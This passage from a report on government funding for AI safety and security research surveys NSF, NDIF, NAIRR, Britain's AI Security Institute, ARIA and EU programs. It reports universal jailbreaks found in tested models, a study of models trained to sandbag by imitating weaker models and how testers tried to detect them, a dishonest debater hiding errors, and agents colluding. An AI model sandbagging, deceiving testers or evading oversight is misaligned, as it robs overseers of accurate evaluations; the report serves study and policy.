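The split works much less well for language models. On a plain reading, the call excluded research on how to stop cleverly worded requests that get past a chatbot's safeguards, because the users who write them are adversaries. It covered research on the same chatbot giving dangerous advice to a confused but honest user, even though both failures may well have the same cause inside the model.

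### What NSF chose

On October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced the first awards, which gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million, or about $990,000 each. (A copy of the news story *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024) is dated June 2024, but the University of Pennsylvania wrote about its awards in December 2023.) NSF spent over $800 million on AI that fiscal year, according to GovCIO, so the new program was a little over 1% of the total.

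According to NSF's published summaries, eight of the 11 projects were about robots, vehicles, power systems or the trial-and-error training often used to control them. A Princeton team, for example, planned to build a system that monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. A project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was about detecting unfamiliar data. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the University of Illinois, focused on systems that generate text or other content. None of the 11 summaries mentions examining a model's internal computation.

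Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that most of the researchers the program funded came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods (using mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified).

The ban on adversaries explains part of this, since it excluded much of the research community built around attacks. The required sections probably mattered as much. "The drone does not hit the ceiling" is easy to state precisely, and control theorists have decades of methods for proving it. It is much harder to write an equivalent sentence for a chatbot, and harder still for a project to find out what a network's neurons do. Interpretability researchers could apply, but they had to promise an end-to-end safety property that the field could not yet deliver.

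The exclusion still allowed some attack-like methods. The University of Virginia won an award for software that searches for rare but realistic traffic situations in which a self-driving car fails. The search works much like an attack, but it was within scope because its purpose was to prevent accidents.

In February 2025, researchers in the program discussed work beyond its scope at the Philadelphia workshop that Alur and colleagues describe. One of four working groups discussed attacks and defenses, and concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to corrupted training data in AI agents and robots. It also wanted more interpretability research, because defenders who know which internal circuit produces a harmful behavior can guard against the inputs that activate it. The participants noted that attackers could use the same knowledge to target their attacks more precisely, and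 that some current studies deal only with toy examples.

### From awards to results

Some of the published research studied models' internals more closely than the award summaries suggest. Wisconsin's project was called "Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild." A year later, *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), also from Wisconsin, presented a way to detect a language model's false statements from its activations. The paper lists NSF as one of several funders, so the program deserves only part of the credit for the result.

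The difficulty they tackled is that checking thousands of a model's answers by hand is slow. Their method starts with unchecked answers, most of which they assume to be true. For each answer it records the model's activations at the last word and subtracts the average over all answers. It then finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and scores each answer by how far it lies along that direction, squared. Take a toy model with only two activations and a main direction of (0.8, 0.6). An answer at (0.5, 0.2) scores

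(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6)² = 0.52² ≈ 0.27

and an answer at (3, 2) scores

(3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6)² = 3.6² ≈ 13

so the method marks the second answer as probably false. The full version combines several directions, then trains a small classifier on these rough labels.

On a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, the method reached an AUC of 0.79 with a version of Llama 2, compared with 0.68 for the best competing method and 0.81 for a classifier trained on correct labels. This is a strong result, but on two of the other three question sets the lead over the best competing method was below 0.02. Du and colleagues used 100 questions with known answers to choose settings such as which layer to read, although they say the method needs no human labels. They also counted an answer as true if it was similar enough to a reference answer, which only approximates truth.

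The Virginia project led more directly to a paper, *CRASH*, which Amar Kulkarni, Shangtong Zhang and Madhur Behl published in 2024 under the same title as the award. Their software controls the other cars in a driving simulator and learns to cause collisions with the car being tested. The researchers then use those collisions to retrain the tested car's planner. They tried it on a simplified two-lane highway, which is much simpler than a city street, but the work meets NSF's demand for evidence beyond a fixed test set.

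The University of Pennsylvania's Synergy project shows what NSF meant by validation. The team planned to test its methods in a mock kitchen (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

### The January 2024 deadline, and the end of the program

NSF took a second set of proposals in January 2024, and universities announced awards from it that autumn. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois received $800,000 to develop measures of safety that a computer can calculate from a language model's outputs. They planned to use optimal transport, a mathematical method that measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. If a model gives very different answers to the same medical question asked in two ways, the distance between the answers is large, and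 researchers can track that distance and try to reduce it.

Another award continued the earlier emphasis on control. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports $400,000 for Kyriakos Vamvoudakis's part of a joint project on autonomous machines such as drones. The project runs until September 2027, according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*.

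NSF now lists the program as archived and gives no reason. The timing makes a political explanation unlikely. The call had always described the program as running in fiscal 2023 and 2024, and HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists an archive date of February 15, 2024, a month after the last deadline and almost a year before the change of administration. NSF let the two-year program expire, but that does not explain why it did not start another, which matters to the grantees. When Zhao and Zhang's award became public in September 2024, they were already planning to ask NSF for more money when it ended, but they would need to find a different program by then.

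### What $800,000 buys

A headline figure of $800,000 makes a grant sound larger than it is. Over three years, it comes to

$800,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $267,000 a year

The university takes a share for overhead, meaning buildings, libraries, administration and so on, which it charges as a percentage of the direct costs of the research. NSF set no special limit on overhead in this program. At a rate of 50%, every dollar spent on research costs the grant $1.50, so the researchers have

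$267,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ $178,000 a year

for students, staff, travel and computing. The remaining $89,000 goes to overhead. In practice universities exempt some costs, such as tuition, so the researchers may keep somewhat more.

Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives the share of the funding that one small partner received in a first-round NSF project. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* (2026) describes a more recent grant to Ziyu Yao for interpretability research on language models, through NSF's general program for early-career professors.

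| Award | Total | Years | Per year | Per year after 50% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy project, maximum | $1,500,000 | 4 | $375,000 | $250,000 |
| Foundation project, maximum | $800,000 | 3 | $267,000 | $178,000 |
| Yao, George Mason University | $674,100 | 5 | $135,000 | $90,000 |
| Vamvoudakis, Georgia Tech | $400,000 | 3 | $133,000 | $89,000 |
| Augusta University's share | $270,913 | 3 | $90,000 | $60,000 |

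NSF's graduate fellowships are a reasonable guide to what a doctoral student costs. They pay $37,000 a year to the student and $16,000 to the university. At that combined rate of $53,000, two students would take $106,000 of an NSF project's $178,000, leaving $72,000 for everything else, including part of the professor's summer salary.

That sum does not go far on large models. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory for its weights at two bytes each. One Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so in practice a lab would need a server with eight of them. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the server would cost

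8 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $210,000 a year

which is more than the whole $178,000. The leftover $72,000 would pay for about four months. A model with 9 billion parameters, the largest that TrojAI tested, fits easily on one chip.

An academic group with a grant of this size can therefore do serious theoretical work and experiments on small models, but it cannot keep a large model running. AI Forge offers about as much for one year as a Foundation project received for three. NSF also responded by no longer expecting each professor to find a server.

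### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In May 2024, Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024) announced the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project to let many researchers use the same loaded model. Inference here means running a finished model rather than training one. NSF gave Northeastern $9 million for the project, almost as much as the first 11 safety awards combined, and David Bau, a computer scientist there, leads it. Sharing makes sense because interpretability experiments use a large model in short bursts. A researcher may need a 405-billion-parameter model for two seconds, then spend the afternoon thinking about the results.

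NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that a researcher writes a script with NNsight, the project's open-source software, and marks the points in the model's computation to read or change. NDIF runs the script on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where the models are already in memory, and some jobs take less than a second. The same script can run on a small model on the researcher's own machine, so mistakes are easy to fix before the real experiment.

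Suppose someone wants to know where a model stores the location of a landmark. They run the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save the activations at layer 20. Then they run "The Colosseum is in the city of" and replace its layer 20 activations at the landmark's name with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome," those activations carry the information that determined the answer. They can repeat the test at every layer to find where the effect begins and ends. They can't do this through an ordinary chatbot service, because it returns only the text.

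This is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models from 6 billion parameters up to Llama 3.1 405B, and an image generator. Academic and educational users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but anyone in the world may run NNsight on their own hardware. People who do not write code can use a web version.

NDIF spares researchers the cost of running large models themselves, but it can host only models whose developers have released the weights. The largest model on its list dates from July 2024. A company could in principle use the same kind of software to let outsiders study a closed model, but NSF's grant gives companies no reason to do so.

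Private money supported Bau's research before NSF's $9 million arrived. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records a grant of $1,095,017 over two years, following earlier support in November 2022. The public grant seems to have complemented this funding rather than displaced it. The philanthropic grants paid for one professor's research, while the public grant paid for equipment that other people's students can use. Bau has since started an open project on reasoning models that uses NDIF's tools. It is harder to tell how much research NDIF has made possible elsewhere, since it relies partly on users to email when they publish.

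### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is broader and is open to any kind of AI research and to other sciences that use AI. Federal agencies and companies supply its resources. The pilot started in January 2024 with partners that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF is now making NAIRR permanent.

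Safety was prominent in the first group of projects, which the White House celebrated in May 2024. Their goals included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and reducing their vulnerability to attack, according to Drexel Magazine's *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim*. The Drexel project used brain-inspired algorithms to make language models more transparent. The University of Utah, writing about the same effort, described the necessary supercomputer time as "a highly-coveted resource."

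The program has grown quickly since then. An earlier NSF page counts more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, and NSF now reports over 800 projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years, including those who used the resource for teaching. These totals cover fields from biomedicine to fusion energy, so they give little indication of how much evaluation, interpretability or attack research the program has supported.

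In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent operations center with $35 million from NSF over five years. The $7 million a year pays for a national website, training, user support and coordination, while the participating agencies and companies still provide the computing. Who donated the machine time hardly matters for most sciences, but it matters more for someone who wants to publish an unflattering test of a partner's model, because the partner can decide what to offer and when to stop.

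## 2023–2026: Britain pays for state testing and a shared alignment fund

Britain has spent most of its money in this field on government-employed testers. In April 2023 the government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. That November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the institute invited outside researchers to apply for grants for the first time.

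The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

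### The budget to 2030

AISI has been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published budgets for AISI and for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate funder of high-risk research that Britain modeled on DARPA:

| Body | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m |
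| ARIA | £184m | £220m | £300m | £300m | £400m |

DSIT's plan amounted to a slow cut for AISI, although its stated aim was to "maintain current operations." With inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million planned for 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, 16% less than AISI had that year. ARIA's budget would more than double over the same period.

AISI's £240 million for the four years from 2026/27 is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget, but it is a lot of money for this field. Its budget of £66 million for 2025/26 is about four times what NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems over both years of the program.

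### State testers and their software

By July 2026 AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), argued that laws achieve little unless the state has experts to act on them, citing the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. The comparison overstates AISI's power, because factory inspectors could enter a mill over the owner's objections, while AISI needs developers' agreement to access their models.

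AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, software that it wrote and released for anyone to use in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

- The dataset contains the tasks, such as 100 hacking challenges, with the correct answers where there are any.
- The solver is the procedure the model follows. It can be a single prompt, or a long loop in which the model types commands, reads the results and tries again.
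- The scorer marks the outcome, for example by looking for a hidden password in the answer, or by asking a second model to grade an essay.

Testers choose the model separately from the test, so they can run the same test on a commercial chatbot and an open-weight model. Any code the model writes runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain mistakes.

Shared software is useful because the solver can affect the score as much as the model does. If one laboratory lets an agent type 50 commands and another allows 500, the second will probably report a higher score for the same model. With Inspect, laboratories can publish their solvers and run each other's.

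Inspect can also repeat each task, which agents need because they may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose an agent solves a challenge on 3 attempts out of 10. The standard error of that 30% success rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14

so another agent that succeeds on 5 attempts out of 10 has not clearly done better. With 1,000 independent attempts the standard error would be about 0.014, and a gap of 20 percentage points would be beyond doubt.

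DSIT calls its own software, Inspect, "an international reference point for AI evaluations." Better evidence of its standing is that METR, a US nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, moved its own tests to Inspect. Inspect does for language models roughly what GARD's Armory did for image classifiers, and it has the same limit, since people still have to come up with new attacks.

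### What AISI found from outside the models

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is a method of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole category of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, the testers needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

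This is good evidence that developers can make attacks harder, but weaker evidence of a trend, because it compares two models in one category and the times depend on the attackers' skill. Anyone relying on those safeguards would also want to know how long the jailbreak keeps working after someone posts it online, since others can then use it without any skill.

Some risks can only be measured by studying people. The AI Security Institute and academic partners tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues, in an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants published in *Science*. The researchers compared people's views after a conversation with those of a control group. Extra training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% improvement would take a model that moved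 opinion by 8 points to about 12. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had worried about, made little difference.

Packing the conversation with factual claims did make the models more persuasive. The researchers checked about 467,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A benchmark of political questions would have missed this, since the same model can be accurate when asked for facts and inaccurate when arguing for a position. The researchers trained some of the models themselves, so the study wasn't purely black-box, but they measured the results without examining the models' internals.

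A state institute is well placed to do research of this size. At an assumed £3 per participant, recruitment alone would cost about £230,000, more than an NSF Foundation project receives in a year.

AISI has also compared open-weight and closed models on cyberattack skills. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Academics who can only get white-box access to open-weight models are therefore less far behind than before, at least on this skill, but so are criminals, who can download the same models and remove their safeguards. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model today, defenders may have only a few months before a similar ability is available to everyone.

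### A white-box study of models that hide their abilities

All of these tests depend on the model trying to do well. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, could look too weak to be dangerous. In 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues, at AISI and partner organizations, studied whether testers could detect sandbagging.

The study used a game format, much as NIST did for TrojAI. A red team fine-tuned five language models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A blue team then had to identify those models, and could use black-box tests, examine the models' activations, or train the models further.

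The blue team could not reliably distinguish the sandbaggers, which deliberately underperformed, from the honest models. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine errors. Linear probes of the models' activations were more promising, but behaviors that the red team had trained into the models could cause false results.

Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Suppose two models each score 30% on a chemistry test, and after fine-tuning one scores 75% and the other 45%. The first may have been sandbagging, or it may have learned the format of the test. A tester who only wants to know how dangerous the first model is can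 use the 75% score without determining why it improved.

Five models is a very small sample, and people had deliberately trained the sandbaggers, so a model that learned to hide its abilities by itself might behave differently. The results are still a fairly strong reason to let testers fine-tune models. AISI can only use the method that worked best if a developer allows this, and a tester with ordinary chatbot access would have only the methods that the red team defeated.

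### Small grants for safety and security

AISI's first grants were for research on how AI affects the systems around it. If a dozen banks used the same model to approve loans, for example, one fault could affect them all at once, even if each bank had tested the model and found it acceptable. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reports that the government announced the grants at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The institute ran the scheme with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) has guidance for businesses and academics.

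It chose 20 projects for seed grants of up to £200,000 each. The grants could total at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million that ministers had announced.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £5 million, deals more directly with evaluation and attack. It covers cyberattacks, other misuse of AI, and ways to stop people from bypassing models' safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects. The closing date was August 1, 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public tenders.

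Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. If AISI liked it, one of its researchers helped them develop the full proposal. This usually took about two weeks, and AISI planned to decide within another four. An applicant might hear the result in about two months, and this speed is valuable because the best open-weight models can be overtaken in that time.

The terms resemble a contract more than an ordinary research grant. AISI pays each month for work already done, after the researchers report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A nonprofit spending £200,000 evenly over a year would have to find nearly £17,000 for the first month's salaries and computing before it received anything. Unlike a large university, a group of three people would find that hard.

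AISI also asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding," a criterion known as additionality. Applicants have an incentive to say that their projects meet it, and AISI has no easy way to check.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant program is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million to fund research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Its agenda includes interpretability, benchmark design, red-teaming and AI control, as well as subjects that have traditionally had little to do with AI safety, such as economics, cognitive science and computational complexity theory (the study of how much work it takes to solve or check a problem).

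Complexity theory is relevant because people may soon have to check AI work that is too long or difficult for them to follow. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides which one is right. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened, helped devise debate in 2018.

A toy example shows how a weak judge could manage this. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The judge asks both systems for the intermediate result after step 512. If they disagree, they must have diverged in the first half. If they agree, they must have diverged in the second. The judge then splits that half in two and asks again. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, and because

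2¹⁰ = 1,024

only one step is left after ten questions. The judge checks it and knows which system was wrong. An honest system wins every time, provided that it can answer the questions.

Real arguments are rarely this easy to split. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing an error that the opponent has no practical way to find. Nobody could then say which half of the argument to examine. Whether better rules can prevent this is partly a mathematical question, which a theorist can study without access to any company's model.

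The advisory board is similarly mixed. It includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, and Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, the branch of complexity theory that debate draws on.

### Who paid, and who got in

The fund had grown from £15 million to over £27 million by February 2026, when the British government announced the first grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other companies were Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and other private funders included Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Public money came from UKRI and ARIA in Britain and from Canadian and Australian public bodies. AISI leads the project, but some of the backers sell the systems that the researchers study, which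 raises a question of independence.

More than 800 applications came in. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries, so the success rate was

60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%

or slightly lower. NSF, by comparison, typically funds about a quarter of the proposals it receives. A low success rate doesn't prove that good research went unfunded, because a well-publicized new fund attracts plenty of weak applications. The shortlist says more. Once reviewers had set aside seven of every eight applications, they still turned down 41 of the 101 that remained.

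Successful applicants received between £50,000 and £1 million. They could also get computing time and regular advice from AISI's alignment researchers, which is unusual for a research grant and probably most useful to people new to the field.

Official accounts of the £27 million differ. In February the government described it as money that was "now available" and promised a second round that summer, so a reader could reasonably assume that some of it was for later applicants. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* instead gives over £27 million as the amount awarded in the first round, to over 60 projects. That is the better reading. It is the later and more specific account, and it fits the other figures, since

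£27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000

is a believable average for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The February announcement also connected the full sum with "some 60 projects." Any second round would therefore have needed new money.

The promised summer round did not go ahead as planned. By August 2026 the AI Security Institute had closed applications and told researchers that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026," although it expected to offer other academic grants. Any researcher who had narrowly missed out in February and planned to apply again had no date for another round.

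The three grant lines total about £36 million at most: £4 million for systemic safety, £5 million for the Challenge Fund and £27 million for alignment. Companies, charities and other governments contributed part of that total, which is a little over half of AISI's budget for 2025/26.

### ARIA: proofs and trustworthy agents

ARIA gives its program directors wide freedom to choose a goal and pay teams to pursue it. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program, which David Dalrymple designed, began from the view that testing can never cover everything a powerful system might do. The original 2024 plan was to have AI systems prove their actions are safe before anyone lets them control something important.

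The plan needed a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI would affect, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a "gatekeeper" that blocks any action without a valid proof. Consider an AI that controls a water tank whose level must stay below 9 meters. The level is now 8 meters, and according to the model, rain can add anything from 0 to 0.5 meters in the next hour. The AI proposes to pump in another 0.4 meters. The highest possible level is

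8 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 8.9 meters

so the gatekeeper allows it. If the AI proposed 0.6 meters, the level could reach 9.1, and the gatekeeper would refuse. It does not need to know how the AI chose its action or whether the AI can be trusted, because it checks only the proof.

Such a proof can fail if its model of the world is wrong. If a storm adds 2 meters in an hour, more than the model allows, the tank overflows even though every step of the proof was correct. Engineers can describe a tank, a power grid or a factory well enough for such proofs to be useful. It is much harder to see how anyone could write a complete model of the people who talk to a chatbot and a definition of harm that a computer could check. The approach is more ambitious than the control research that NSF funded, but it has the same strengths and much the same difficulty with language models.

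ARIA's Scaling Trust, a £50 million program led by Alex Obadia, deals with AI agents that act for different people. Suppose a shop's agent negotiates a price with a supplier's agent. Each might need proof that the other has permission to sign a contract, without revealing its own budget or customer list. Cryptography can already prove some facts while keeping others secret. ARIA wants tools that let agents do this, basic research on the guarantees behind those tools, and an open arena in which teams try to break each other's systems.

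The arena applies the lesson of GARD by letting attackers study the defenses and adapt. Testing one agent at a time would also miss some of the failures that Scaling Trust addresses, such as when two agents each follow their instructions perfectly but agree on something that neither owner would have accepted.

### The October 2026 package

The flat budget DSIT published for AISI lasted only a year. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, equal to half its allocation for the four years to 2029/30. The Treasury said the money would pay for research, testing new systems, and technical standards for reducing risks. The standards were a recent priority; twelve days earlier, Narayan had promised AISI a significant role in shaping them, as Britain prepared to make AI a central subject of its G20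 presidency.

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it had to spend it all in one year, its budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back, which would suit buying computing time much better than hiring people.

The Treasury also did not set aside a share for outside researchers. It described the new money as funding for AISI's own testing and research and did not mention grants. AISI may still award some of it as grants, but universities cannot plan on that.

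*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the increase for AISI was part of a package worth more than £700 million, which the chancellor, John Healey, presented to Parliament four days later. AISI's share is about a sixth. Most of the other security money is for defending against AI or using AI for defense. It includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI agents that operate outside their intended controls and respond to incidents, and £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The new unit will depend on some of the same research as AISI, because it needs a reliable way to tell from an agent's behavior whether it has gone wrong.

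A new AI Biosecurity Lab accounts for another £100 million of public money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's total funding at up to £300 million, but the other £200 million consists of commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models. Credits are valuable to researchers who need to run a model many thousands of times, but they cannot pay salaries, and they cost the company less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity.

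For outside researchers, a modest part of AISI's £120 million would go a long way. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000, grants for all 41 of the shortlisted applicants that AISI turned down would cost

41 × £450,000 ≈ £18 million

or about 15% of the new money.

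## 2018–2026: Europe, Canada and Asia

AISI can test a company's model only if the company agrees. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to evaluate the most capable models and restrict their availability, so the Commission now needs tests that would hold up in a legal dispute. The Commission's research funding began with a broader aim. In 2018 it appointed an expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines listed robustness and transparency among the requirements for "trustworthy AI," a phrase EU funding calls have used ever since. Canada and several Asian governments also have programs, which fund quite different things.

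### Horizon Europe's research calls

Horizon Europe is the EU's research program for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission announces a topic, teams from several countries apply together, and outside experts score each proposal out of 15. A 2021 topic on trustworthy AI offered €36 million and attracted 38 proposals, according to Ideal-ist's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*. Transparency was one of five research areas applicants could choose from. The others included energy-efficient AI and AI for small devices, so the budget doesn't show how much money went to explaining or testing models.

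Competition later became much tougher. The Commission planned a €30 million topic called "Explainable and Robust AI" but canceled it in November 2023, as Ideal-ist records, and reopened it the following April with €15 million. Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI* gives the results. Reviewers judged 92 of the 131 proposals good enough to fund, and the Commission chose three, so the success rate was

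3 ÷ 131 ≈ 2.3%

or less than a third of the rate at Britain's Alignment Project. The lowest score that won funding was 15 out of 15. Eleven other proposals scored at least 14, and the gap between them and the winners may well be smaller than the usual disagreement between reviewers.

Applying also took a lot of work, as proposals could run to 45 pages. If each proposal took its partners three months of work in total, the 131 teams spent nearly 33 years of work competing for three grants.

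A funding total for "trustworthy AI" would count very different kinds of research equally. HaDEA, the agency that manages these grants, presents six projects in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). TRUMAN develops protection against attacks on AI systems, and FAITH is building a way to assess trustworthiness in seven fields, from robotics to education. TURING, however, builds generative models of physical systems such as turbulence and weather.

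Two EU calls focus on AI security. The first, a 2023 topic listed on CORDIS as *Security of robust AI systems*, responded to concerns about adversarial attacks and poisoned training data. DevelopmentAid counts 54 proposals for it, and published sources give its budget as either €12 million or €15 million. A larger call closed on September 15, 2026. *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, gives its budget as €21.2 million for four or five projects. The projects are meant to make models resist attacks, detect manipulated training data, and let organizations train and use models without exposing private information.

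According to NKCS's *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025), a German guide to the same call, nonprofits can recover all their costs and companies 70%. Organizations controlled by owners outside the EU and its associated countries are not eligible. A Paris laboratory that belongs to a US company therefore can't take part, even if it has the weights of a model that the other researchers want to study.

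Some member states also run their own programs. In 2023, Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, the Cyberagentur, opened a competition on robust and secure machine learning. Eleven teams submitted concepts, and five went on to a second phase after a review involving the armed forces and the national cybersecurity office. Like DARPA, the agency can drop a weak team before spending much on it.

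### ELSA: one network's results

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a research network that began with 26 institutions and companies. It won its grant under a 2021 funding topic that received only two proposals. The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* lists its EU budget as €7.4 million from September 2022 to August 2026, and ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) reports another €2.5 million from Britain and Switzerland.

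CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* reports results up to August 2025, including a set of tools that automatically check how robust malware detectors are. An attacker can change any pixel in a picture to fool an image classifier, but malware must still run after it is changed. One method that keeps it working is to add bytes to a part of the file that the computer never executes. Suppose a detector catches 98 of 100 malicious files, but only 40 after a tool has padded them this way. The 40 is closer to what a buyer needs to know than the 98 a vendor would advertise.

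Other ELSA researchers worked on networks that are explainable by design. Some compare a new case with stored examples, or prototypes, so a user can see which past X-ray led the system to its diagnosis. This avoids a weakness of some XAI methods that fit a separate, simpler model to a finished network. But the user still has to judge whether the two X-rays are alike in a medically relevant way.

ELSA's members had written more than 270 papers by then, but this is weak evidence of the grant's effect because academics often credit several funders for one paper. ELSA held 11 competitions in the 18 months to August 2025. These are more useful to outsiders, who can download the data and submit their own methods. ELSA (2026) lists a study with SaferAI, a nonprofit that now also works for the Commission, on AI's effect on cybersecurity risk.

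### Testing facilities for products

The EU's largest investment in testing is for products, through four testing and experimentation facilities that cover healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* puts their total budget at more than €220 million. Each has €40 million to €60 million, half from the EU's Digital Europe program and the rest from national and other sources, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. They have sites in 16 countries.

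A company with a weeding robot might use the farming facility to test whether the robot can tell lettuce from weeds in a muddy field. Such evaluation may prevent expensive mistakes. But the facilities are for technology that is nearly ready to sell, so little of the €220 million is likely to fund research on new test methods or the dangerous abilities of chatbots.

### How the AI Act creates demand for tests

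The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure, and it names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that developers must deal with. Companies need tests to show that they meet each requirement. To test robustness, for example, someone must first decide which attacks to try and how many failures are acceptable.

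General-purpose models have separate rules. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, took

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

operations, nearly four times the limit. A model with 9 billion parameters and the same training text would need about 8.4 × 10²³, well below it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks it finds.

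A code of practice sets out how developers can show that they comply, including by bringing in external evaluators. The European Commission has asked experts what qualifications and independence those evaluators should have. The code gives testing organizations reason to expect paying customers and makes the rules on their independence important.

The Commission's AI Office checks the developers' work, and as a regulator it needs more from a test than a researcher does. If a model solves 62% of a set of hacking tasks, a researcher can publish the score and leave others to debate what it means. An official who wants to restrict the model has to justify a limit, say 60%, show that a second run would give a similar score, and connect the score to actual harm.

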